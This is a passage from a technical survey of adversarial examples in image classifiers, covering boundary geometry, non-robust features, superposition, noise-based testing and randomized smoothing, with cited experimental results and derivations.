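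In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) examined whether the boundary could be close simply because the classifier makes a few mistakes somewhere. They used an artificial problem where they knew the right answer at every point. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on.

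"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new random points, and its estimated error rate was below one in 10 million. A gradient search then moved each point along its own sphere, so that the right answer could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

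The reason is that a high-dimensional sphere has almost all its surface near the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. Suppose all the errors lie in a cap around the north pole and make up a share μ of the surface. The cap must then start at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A typical point is near the equator, so this is also roughly its distance to the nearest error. A known theorem in geometry shows that a cap is the best case: no other set of the same size is further away on average. Hence, for any classifier at all,

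average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

In 500 dimensions, a network with an error rate of 1% can have an average distance to the boundary of at most about 0.10. At an error rate of one in 10 million the limit is 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles it. Doubling it again would take an error rate of about one in 10²⁵. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs on this problem, and the networks' average distances were close to the limit wherever the error rate could be measured.

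The bound says nothing about a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist here. One of the three designs squares its hidden values and always has an ellipsoid as its boundary:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It is perfect if every α is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached that solution. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 α's ended up outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about one in 10²⁰. Some α's were too large and others too small, and for a random point these mistakes cancel, just as random signs do in the linear sum. An attacker can move the point towards an axis whose α is wrong.

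Gilmer and colleagues also started this design from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps there were adversarial examples again. Mickisch and colleagues similarly found that, on clothing images, the boundary moved closer to the inputs while accuracy was still improving. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, even if that makes the worst case worse.

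Real images may not meet the conditions of the bound. The points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, whereas handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. On MNIST, the average distance to the errors can therefore depend far more on the direction in which they lie than on how many there are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors by cutting off 1% of the digits with a plane across the direction of greatest variation. The average distance to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry of the digits requires. A different plane, across a direction in which digits hardly vary, cuts off only 0.01% of them but lies at an average distance of 0.084.

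The CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section are not at any such limit either. Adversarial training moved their boundary several times further away, even though it made them less accurate on unaltered photographs. If the ordinary network had been at the limit, training could have increased the distance only by reducing the number of mistakes.

Photographs differ from the spheres in another way. The bound counts errors only at inputs that the data source can produce, and a camera may practically never produce a photograph with a precise faint pattern added. An image network could therefore classify every natural photograph correctly and still have a boundary very close to each one.

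### Faint patterns that predict the right answer

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the images themselves. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

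average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause errors. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the use of such features, because it rewards accuracy without accounting for possible attacks.

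A feature can be both reliable and fragile, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in an image is on average 0.02 above or below mid-grey, in a fixed pattern for one category and the opposite pattern for the other. Each value also has independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.25. A classifier that uses a single value is right only 53% of the time. The best classifier multiplies each value's difference from mid-grey by the sign of the pattern and adds up the results. Its score averages 61 with a standard deviation of 14, and it makes about five mistakes in a million. But changing each value by 8/255 can shift the score by 96, which is enough to flip more than 99% of its answers.

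This supplies the explanation that the linear argument lacked. The scores are small because the pattern is faint, but the classifier is still accurate because the noise cancels. Its boundary is where it must be for the classifier to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two overlapping normal distributions. In their setting, the classifier is vulnerable because the attacker's measure of distance differs from the one implied by the data. The attacker's measure treats all directions alike, while the other counts a small step as large if it is along a direction in which the data vary little.

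To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. They made a small adversarial change to each CIFAR-10 photograph so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different category they had chosen, then labelled it with that category. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled a cat, though a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

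With targets chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% right. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original set got 95.3%. In a second version, the target depended on the true category, so every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned to recognise what people see in these pictures would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the adversarial changes, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their categories.

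They also tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values as the photograph in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The adjusted images mostly kept only what that network used. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on unaltered test photographs and under attack. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. So the vulnerability depends on the training images as well as the training method.

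Faint traces of visible features can explain part of the result with random targets. An adversarial change towards "cat" may contain cat-like shapes or colours, which the new network could pick up. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They are less of a problem for the second version, where the visible content points strongly to the wrong answer.

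Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples don't have to contain useful patterns. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained separately on the same task, to stay correct. With changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. It transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each picture to the next category in the list.

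| Attack used to make the training set | New network gives the true category | New network gives the next category in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

*Answers of the new network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, in Nakkiran's experiments.*

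With the non-transferring attack, the new network learned the visible content and almost nothing else. Even with the standard L-infinity attack, it relied more on visible content than on the adversarial pattern, so the size of the original effect depends a good deal on how the images are changed.

The black and white images provide a second counterexample, since they have no faint predictive pattern. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of them, 10% of which had the wrong label. The network was robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel value by 0.01 was enough to change its classification of almost every test image, although a linear classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9. The boundary moved close to the test images because the network bent it around the mislabelled ones.

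Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the examples that taught the new network nothing were the ones that did not transfer, as their explanation would predict. In their own experiments, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by attacks designed for another network.

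Neither side measured which kind of crossing is closer. Nakkiran allowed L2 changes of up to 2.5, at least ten times what Paiton and colleagues needed for nearly every photograph. The useless crossings may be plentiful at 2.5 and still be much farther from the image than the useful ones. One could find out by comparing the length of the smallest non-transferring change to each image with that of the smallest change of any kind.

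### Features that share directions inside the network

A different explanation starts from how a network stores what it has found in an image. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, often describe each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers that the layer outputs). A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. It can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once. If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length 1) and strength aᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

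aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most of the aᵢ are zero, so the interference is small and the network can suppress it with a threshold. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes feature j in the same direction. These small contributions add up across features just as they do across pixels in the linear case.

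For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a direction with all 100 directions, including itself, add up to at least 100/20 = 5 on average. An attacker who can change all the features freely can therefore move a typical reading about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far as one who makes a change of the same L2 length to the target feature alone. The factor is not large, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it compounds, because false activations in one layer become the input to the next.

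Gorton and Lewis studied networks of this size, which squeeze 100 input features through 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature occurs, since overlapping directions cause less error when features are rarely active together. In 30 networks, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability to small changes in the input, although vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. To test the reverse effect, they trained the same kind of network on adversarial examples. This reduced the number of features per hidden unit, and in the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large.

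In these toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, the experiments could only show that changing robustness changes superposition, because nobody has a method for directly setting the amount of superposition in a real network. The experiments also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned list. The autoencoders had smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, as one would expect if fewer features were sharing space.

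Adversarial training might make the activations easier to rebuild by reducing the number of directions in which they vary at all, rather than by reducing superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no alternative to superposition, but putting all activations on the same scale, as they did, doesn't rule this one out. Even if adversarial training does reduce superposition in ResNet18, it could move the boundary in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect.

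Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on a task where the right answer can always be computed. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this information through m numbers, with m smaller than k. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer while the original class still has the largest total.

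They derived the best change for raising class t over class s:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The changes found by gradient search closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is less impressive than it looks, because the network is linear and a gradient search on a linear network follows nearly the same formula. It is more telling that the attacks disappeared when the network had enough room. With m equal to k, the network gave the classes perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

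The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently when the inputs for different classes occurred independently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When the classes occurred together in a strong cyclic pattern, nearly all the networks arranged them the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

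The evidence from image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changes the network's answer from truck to car also changes the scores for horse and ship. The researchers tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 units, but only 0.16 with 10. Without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 at the lowest setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Much stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation to 0.79.

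Interference between classes in the last layer is therefore least informative about the attack when the network has no artificial bottleneck. Features may still interfere in earlier layers, where this method can't detect it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

### Class regions that spread through the whole space

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole region that a network assigns to a category, well away from any photograph. For a category such as "cat", they consider all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the slope of the cat probability until it passes 0.9, keeping each pixel between 0 and 1. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill with the participation ratio,

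(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a category's region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a category. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network's region and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each category's region fills so much of the space that every image is close to every region.

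They support this with a simple model. Take a random point in a D-dimensional unit cube and a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the cube. The average squared distance between them is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and each of them contributes 1/6. With D = 3,072 and the half-axes they chose (between 6 and 30), a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509, nearly as far as another random point, which is at 512. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid the formula gives about 11. The actual value is about 50, the figure that Salvatore and colleagues report, because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

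The model gets the trend right but overestimates the distance. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the boundary of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is usually within 0.25 of a photograph. In the model, distance also depends on size as well as dimension. An ellipsoid with R = 1 and full dimension, like the tiny cube in the first section, would be at a squared distance of about 470, hardly closer than a random point.

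Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a small change can turn any noise image into one that the network confidently classifies as a cat, the samples are still almost uniform noise when the search stops, and their ratio is close to 3,072 for that reason alone. A high ratio then mostly shows that the region is close to every starting point. In CLIP, a network that matches images to text, the regions for meaningful descriptions and for a string of random letters had practically the same dimension, and all the samples looked like noise, as one would expect if the ratio mainly reflected the starting points.

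The comparison with photographs also isn't like for like, because the estimate of 10 to 20 dimensions covers only pictures that somebody took, while the network's region contains everything the network would accept. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise in all 3,072 values, but the estimate doesn't include such pictures.

The main test of the explanation uses 18 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy (the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack). Their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. As it rose, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and noise images needed larger changes to reach the region. In a separate check, the distances from photographs and from noise were strongly correlated. In one of the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional regions were recognisable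 as horses, dogs or deer, even though the search had started from noise. The ratio therefore does reflect a real property of robust networks, because the search there turns many different noise images into similar pictures.

It is unclear whether low dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could produce both, and the way the samples are made would tend to make dimension and distance move together anyway. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its regions still have nearly full dimension. To show causation, researchers would have to train networks to have low-dimensional regions without using adversarial examples, and then attack them.

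### Which explanations can be true together

Most of the other explanations rely partly on small changes adding up. A faint pattern across thousands of pixels adds up to a large change in score, as does interference from many features. But this doesn't explain why the scores of ordinary images are small enough for such a change to overcome, so one of the other explanations has to account for that.

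Predictive patterns and superposition are also compatible explanations, but the first places the cause in the data and the second in the network. The calculation with the faint pattern has only one feature, so there is no interference, yet the boundary is still close. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks vanish once the network has enough dimensions, even though the data stay the same. Each cause is therefore sufficient on its own in a toy setting, but it is not known how much each contributes in a real network.

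The relabelling experiment can't settle this, because Gorton and Lewis can explain its result too. They say that adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. A better test would use the images that Ilyas and colleagues cleaned of fragile patterns. Ordinary training on these images produces a more robust network, and one could measure whether that network also has less superposition. If it doesn't, the fragile patterns are the more likely cause of the vulnerability. If it does, one would still need to change superposition directly, with the data fixed, to separate the two causes.

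High-dimensional regions may be a result of the other causes rather than a separate one, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile patterns alone can't explain why the regions of robust networks shrink in so many dimensions at once. A network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns would also need a larger and more coherent change before it classified noise as a cat, and the samples would then fill fewer dimensions.

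The geometric argument gives the clearest numerical prediction, because it sets a maximum distance from inputs to the boundary for a given error rate. Networks on the concentric spheres come close to this maximum, while the MNIST network falls short of it by a factor of about five. The bound therefore doesn't explain most of the closeness for real images.

### When some vulnerability is unavoidable

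Whatever makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial changes, some of the added error may remain however good the training is. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how large this remaining error can be when labels are uncertain. In their setting, an input x has label 1 with probability η(x) and label 0 otherwise. The best classifier for ordinary inputs answers 1 wherever η(x) is at least one half, and it still makes some mistakes.

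They compare every classifier f with this minimum. Let E₀ be the extra error rate of f on ordinary inputs, and E_r its extra error rate when an attacker can move each input by an L2 distance of up to r. Let B_r be the probability that an input lies within r of a point where f gives a different answer. They prove that

½ (E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r

The harm from an attack is therefore within a factor of two of the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs close to the boundary.

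A classifier can't always make both terms small. Suppose η is above one half in a narrow interval and below one half on either side. The classifier can give the interval its own label, which creates two more boundary points with vulnerable inputs around each, or it can ignore the interval and make ordinary mistakes inside it. If the interval has width h and η moves away from one half by about h^β, ignoring it adds about h × h^β to the total of the two terms, while keeping it adds about r. With β = 1, these amounts are equal when h is about √r, so ignoring any narrower interval gives a lower total.

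Many such intervals together give an unavoidable cost. Let α describe how rare ambiguous inputs are, so that the share of inputs with η within t of one half is at most proportional to t^α. When αβ is less than 1, the cost in the worst case is of order

r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

With several input dimensions, β is the smoothness of η in its roughest direction. For β = 1 and α = ½, the added error grows as r^(3/4), so halving the attacker's reach r reduces it by only about 40%. Even someone who knew the distribution of inputs and labels exactly would face this added error, so no amount of training data can remove it.

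Limited data add a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In one of their examples, with a single input dimension and r = n^(−1/2) for n training examples, the best possible E_r shrinks as n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best possible rate for ordinary accuracy, E_r shrinks only as n^(−1/3). The ratio between the two grows very slowly, reaching about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

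These are worst-case results over a whole class of distributions, and photographs may not belong to that class. The proofs assume that inputs occur everywhere in the unit cube with a density that is never close to zero, whereas photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images. The unavoidable loss also depends on inputs that are almost equally likely to belong to either class, and most people can easily tell a ship from a frog. If the labels are certain and the classes are more than 2r apart, a boundary halfway between them is more than r from every input, so the attacker can't move any input across it and the unavoidable loss is zero.

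## Why random testing misses nearby boundaries

The simplest way to look for a nearby boundary is to add random noise to many copies of an input and check whether the classifier's answer changes for any of them. This method can be used on any classifier without seeing its weights or gradients. But noise crosses a boundary only if enough of it points toward the boundary, which is very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions.

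### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is a flat plane at distance e. A tester adds noise picked uniformly from a ball of radius r in n dimensions, where r is larger than e. The noisy image crosses the plane exactly when the component of the noise pointing straight at the plane exceeds e.

In many dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so the noise nearly always has a length close to r. Like any coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere, its component towards the plane is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation r/√n, so

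chance of crossing ≈ Φ(−e√n / r)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has n = 3,072, so √n is about 55. If r is ten times e, the chance that a noisy copy crosses the boundary is Φ(−5.54), or about 1.5 in 100 million (1.4 using the exact volume beyond the plane). A tester would need about 50 million noisy copies for an even chance of seeing the answer change at least once. An attacker who knows the right direction can change the answer on the first try, with a change one-tenth as long.

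Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, a paper they revised in 2024, prove an upper limit on this chance:

½ (1 − e²/r²)^(n/2)

In the example, the limit is about seven times too high, but it shows clearly that the chance falls exponentially with n. With twice as many dimensions and the same e and r, the true chance drops to about 2 in 10^15.

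Drawing more random samples helps only a little. With 2,000 draws in 3,072 dimensions, the noise must be about 16 times as long as the distance to the boundary for an even chance that at least one draw crosses it. With a million draws, it must be 11 or 12 times as long, and with a billion, 9 times.

Searching within even a small fraction of the dimensions finds much closer boundaries than testing random directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that, with n input dimensions, a nearly flat boundary is typically about √n times as far away along a random line as along the shortest route. Searching for the shortest change within m random dimensions reduces this factor to √(n/m). When m is 1% of n, the predicted factor is 10, and they measured averages between 10.4 and 11 on four image networks.

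### 2,000 noisy copies of each image

Sutton and colleagues compared attacks with random noise on real images. They trained a small network for each pair of categories in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and also used two ready-made ImageNet networks. Their attack computed the slope of the loss at the image and moved along that one direction in small steps, up to a total length of 5, until the network's answer changed. For every image on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes from a ball up to ten times as large as the attack.

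| Images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to the attack | Flipped by noise, 2 × attack | 5 × attack | 10 × attack | Flat boundary, 10 × attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 0.1% or 99% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% | practically 0 |
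| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% | practically 0 |

*Results on test images. An image counts as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 random changes altered the answer, and the percentages are shares of the vulnerable images. The first three rows are medians over pairs of categories. The last column is the prediction for a plane at the attack's distance.*

Sutton and colleagues copied each grey Fashion-MNIST image into three colour channels, so the prediction depends on whether the noise varied separately in each channel. If it did, the noise had 2,352 dimensions and should have changed the classification of 0.1% of the images. If all three channels received the same noise, it had 784 dimensions and should have changed 99%.

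Random noise twice the length of the adversarial perturbation almost never changed the networks' answers, even though nearly all the CIFAR-10 images were vulnerable to attack. This is the paper's main finding, and it holds on every dataset. A tester who relied on such noise would have concluded that the networks were safe.

At ten times the length, however, noise flipped a median of about 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images across nine pairs of categories, more than 10,000 times the share that a flat boundary would allow. Across all 45 pairs in the full results, the median is 29%, and the share ranges from 5% for deer and horses to 59% for dogs and trucks. The flat model predicts far too low a share for every pair.

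One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. It followed a single straight line, so its length is only an upper bound. Two examples from Sutton and colleagues allow a rough check. For a picture of a cat, the attack had length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 altered the answer. A flat boundary 0.61 away would produce that rate. For an aeroplane, the attack had length 0.39, and four of 2,000 random changes altered the answer, which corresponds to a flat boundary 0.20 away. Attacks two or three times longer than necessary would therefore account for both results.

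Errors of that size are plausible. The attack found nothing for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and almost half of the Fashion-MNIST ones. The more thorough search by Paiton and colleagues, run on an ordinary network, found the boundary within 0.5 of every photograph they tried. However, that network separated ten categories rather than two, so its boundaries may actually have been closer.

Curvature could also raise the number of flips. If the boundary wraps around the image, noise that moves sideways can end up beyond it. For the cat, an average curvature of only 0.007, equal to that of a sphere with a radius of about 140, would explain the 83 flips. However, the average curvatures measured next to real images are mostly negative, which makes noise cross the boundary even less often than it would cross a plane. But those measurements describe only a small patch of the boundary, and noise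 this large reaches far beyond that patch.

The noise may also have crossed boundaries unrelated to the one that the attack found. Sutton and colleagues didn't clip the noisy images to the legal range of 0 to 1 before classifying them, and the largest change to a single colour value of the cat image was about 1.8. Training doesn't determine how a network should classify images with values outside the legal range.

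In the flat model, only the ratio between the noise and the boundary distance matters, but in the experiments the absolute size of the noise seems to have mattered too. In the ten CIFAR-10 pairs with the shortest attacks, whose lengths averaged less than 0.7, noise at ten times the attack length flipped a median of about 9% of the vulnerable images. In the 17 pairs with attack lengths averaging more than 1.1, the median was 32%, also at ten times the attack length. Boundaries far from the image would produce this pattern, but so would an attack that overestimates long distances more than short ones. Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack and clipped noise would help distinguish these explanations.

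### When noise does reveal the danger

The flat model can also be used to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value causes errors in a share μ of the copies, a flat boundary must be at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). In a CIFAR-10 example from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error only 0.23 away, although the noise vector is about 5.5 long. A tester who sees any errors in noise should therefore expect adversarial examples much closer to the image than the noisy copies are.

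To test this on networks trained for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that gave each image a 1% error rate. They then compared the distance implied by that noise level with the distance to the nearest error that a many-step gradient search could find. For most images, the two distances were close. The difference was largest for the adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were further away than the noise suggested. The flat model predicted distances well when the attack was stronger, which supports the idea that overestimated distances account for much of the discrepancy in the experiments of Sutton and colleagues.

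The prediction can still be badly wrong for a single image. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.246. A search for the poodle region found it at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about an eighth of the distance to the poodle region that the noise had revealed.

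Sutton and colleagues constructed two artificial problems that show when noise misses a boundary and when it finds one. In the first, the points of each class fill a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 2e apart. If e is small, the balls overlap almost completely. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to the plane that passes through its centre at right angles to the line joining the two centres. A parallel boundary halfway between the centres therefore classifies almost every point correctly, and its distance from a typical point is about e.

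When e = 0.05 and the inputs have as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 photograph, this classifier is wrong on about 0.3% of the points. Adding noise with a radius of 2.5 raises the error rate to about 15%. When the inputs have as many dimensions as an ImageNet photograph, the same noise causes an error about 3 times in 10^13, even though its radius is 50 times the typical distance to the boundary.

The second problem is the exception, because its two classes fill the two halves of a single ball and meet at the flat faces with no gap. The typical distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. As n grows, the chance that noise of radius r changes the answer for a random point approaches arctan(r)/π, which is 25% for r = 1 and 3% for r = 0.1. With a fixed gap between the halves, the chance again falls exponentially with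 n.

Noise therefore reveals boundaries out to a few times r/√n. If the margin is wider than this, a noise test will not find the boundary, but the margin may still be much too narrow to stop an attacker.

### Training on noise

If noise tests miss boundaries, we might expect training on noisy images to leave them in place. Sutton and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with fresh random noise on every training image, then attacked them without noise.

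| Radius of the training noise | Accuracy | Vulnerable to the attack | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| 3.2 | 95.1% | 96.8% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 85.7% | 96.1% | 0.83 |
| 32 | 84.6% | 97.7% | 0.95 |

*Medians over the same nine pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, on test images.*

Strong noise lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points and left nearly all the correctly classified images vulnerable. Part of the increase in attack length at the highest setting may only reflect a change in which images are averaged. Sutton and colleagues point out that a less accurate network misclassifies more of the images that were already close to the boundary, and these drop out of the average.

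The size of the noise explains much of why random testing misses nearby boundaries. Noise of radius 3.2 changes each colour value by about 0.06, so a flat boundary at a distance of 0.83 is about 14 standard deviations away, and the noisy training images never cross it. At radius 32, about 7% of them would cross, but each colour value would change by about 0.58, which destroys much of the picture.

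Noise training may help a little more than the table suggests, because the attack may also have become better at finding the boundary. A single slope points to the boundary more reliably in a smoother network. With their stronger attack, Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to adversarial examples, though adversarial training improved it more. Networks also have difficulty learning to classify noisy images. One of their networks correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images at σ = 0.15, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

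### What a clean test result establishes

Random testing can limit how often a classifier is likely to fail, but not how close the nearest boundary is. If a classifier fails a random test with probability p, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. After N passes, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 2,000 tests the limit is 0.15%, and for a million it is 3 in a million. The 95% means that someone who always reasons this way will state a false limit at most one time in 20.

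This rule holds for any classifier, regardless of its number of dimensions or the shape of its boundary. But p is the failure rate under the input distribution the tester used. If a million random tests of the tent function from the first section find no failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in a million for p. That limit is correct, since the true rate is one in a billion, but an attacker who knows where the tent is can choose an input inside it every time.

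The tester also has to vary whatever the conclusion is meant to cover. If 2,000 noisy copies of one photograph all pass, the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to noise around that photograph. To get a limit for new photographs, the tester has to draw a new photograph for each test.

A clean result carries over to a different distribution only if the two distributions overlap enough. If the new distribution makes no set of inputs more than k times as likely as the tested one did, the failure rate under it is below 3k/N after N clean tests. No finite k exists for an attacker who always submits the same carefully chosen image. Even when the distribution stays the same, limiting the failure rate to one in a billion requires three billion clean tests. Estimates based on a network's internals can sometimes establish lower failure rates, but they need further assumptions.

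### Randomized smoothing

Gaussian noise around an image overlaps heavily with Gaussian noise around a slightly altered version of it. Randomized smoothing uses this overlap to turn noise tests into a guarantee against every small change, including an attacker's. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees of this kind. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the classifier's votes on noisy copies alone.

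Any classifier f, such as a neural network, can be turned into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If there are two categories and f answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then g also answers "cat". How much can an attacker lower p by moving x by δ?

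Among all classifiers with the same p, Cohen and colleagues show that the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. A share p of the noise around x lies on the cat side, so this boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving x towards it by δ leaves "cat" with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Every other classifier f with the same p keeps at least as many votes, so g's answer cannot change within distance R of x. With more than two categories, the radius is ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two answers.

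For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of the votes are for "cat", R is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. Noise with this σ has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the guarantee covers only changes much smaller than the noise.

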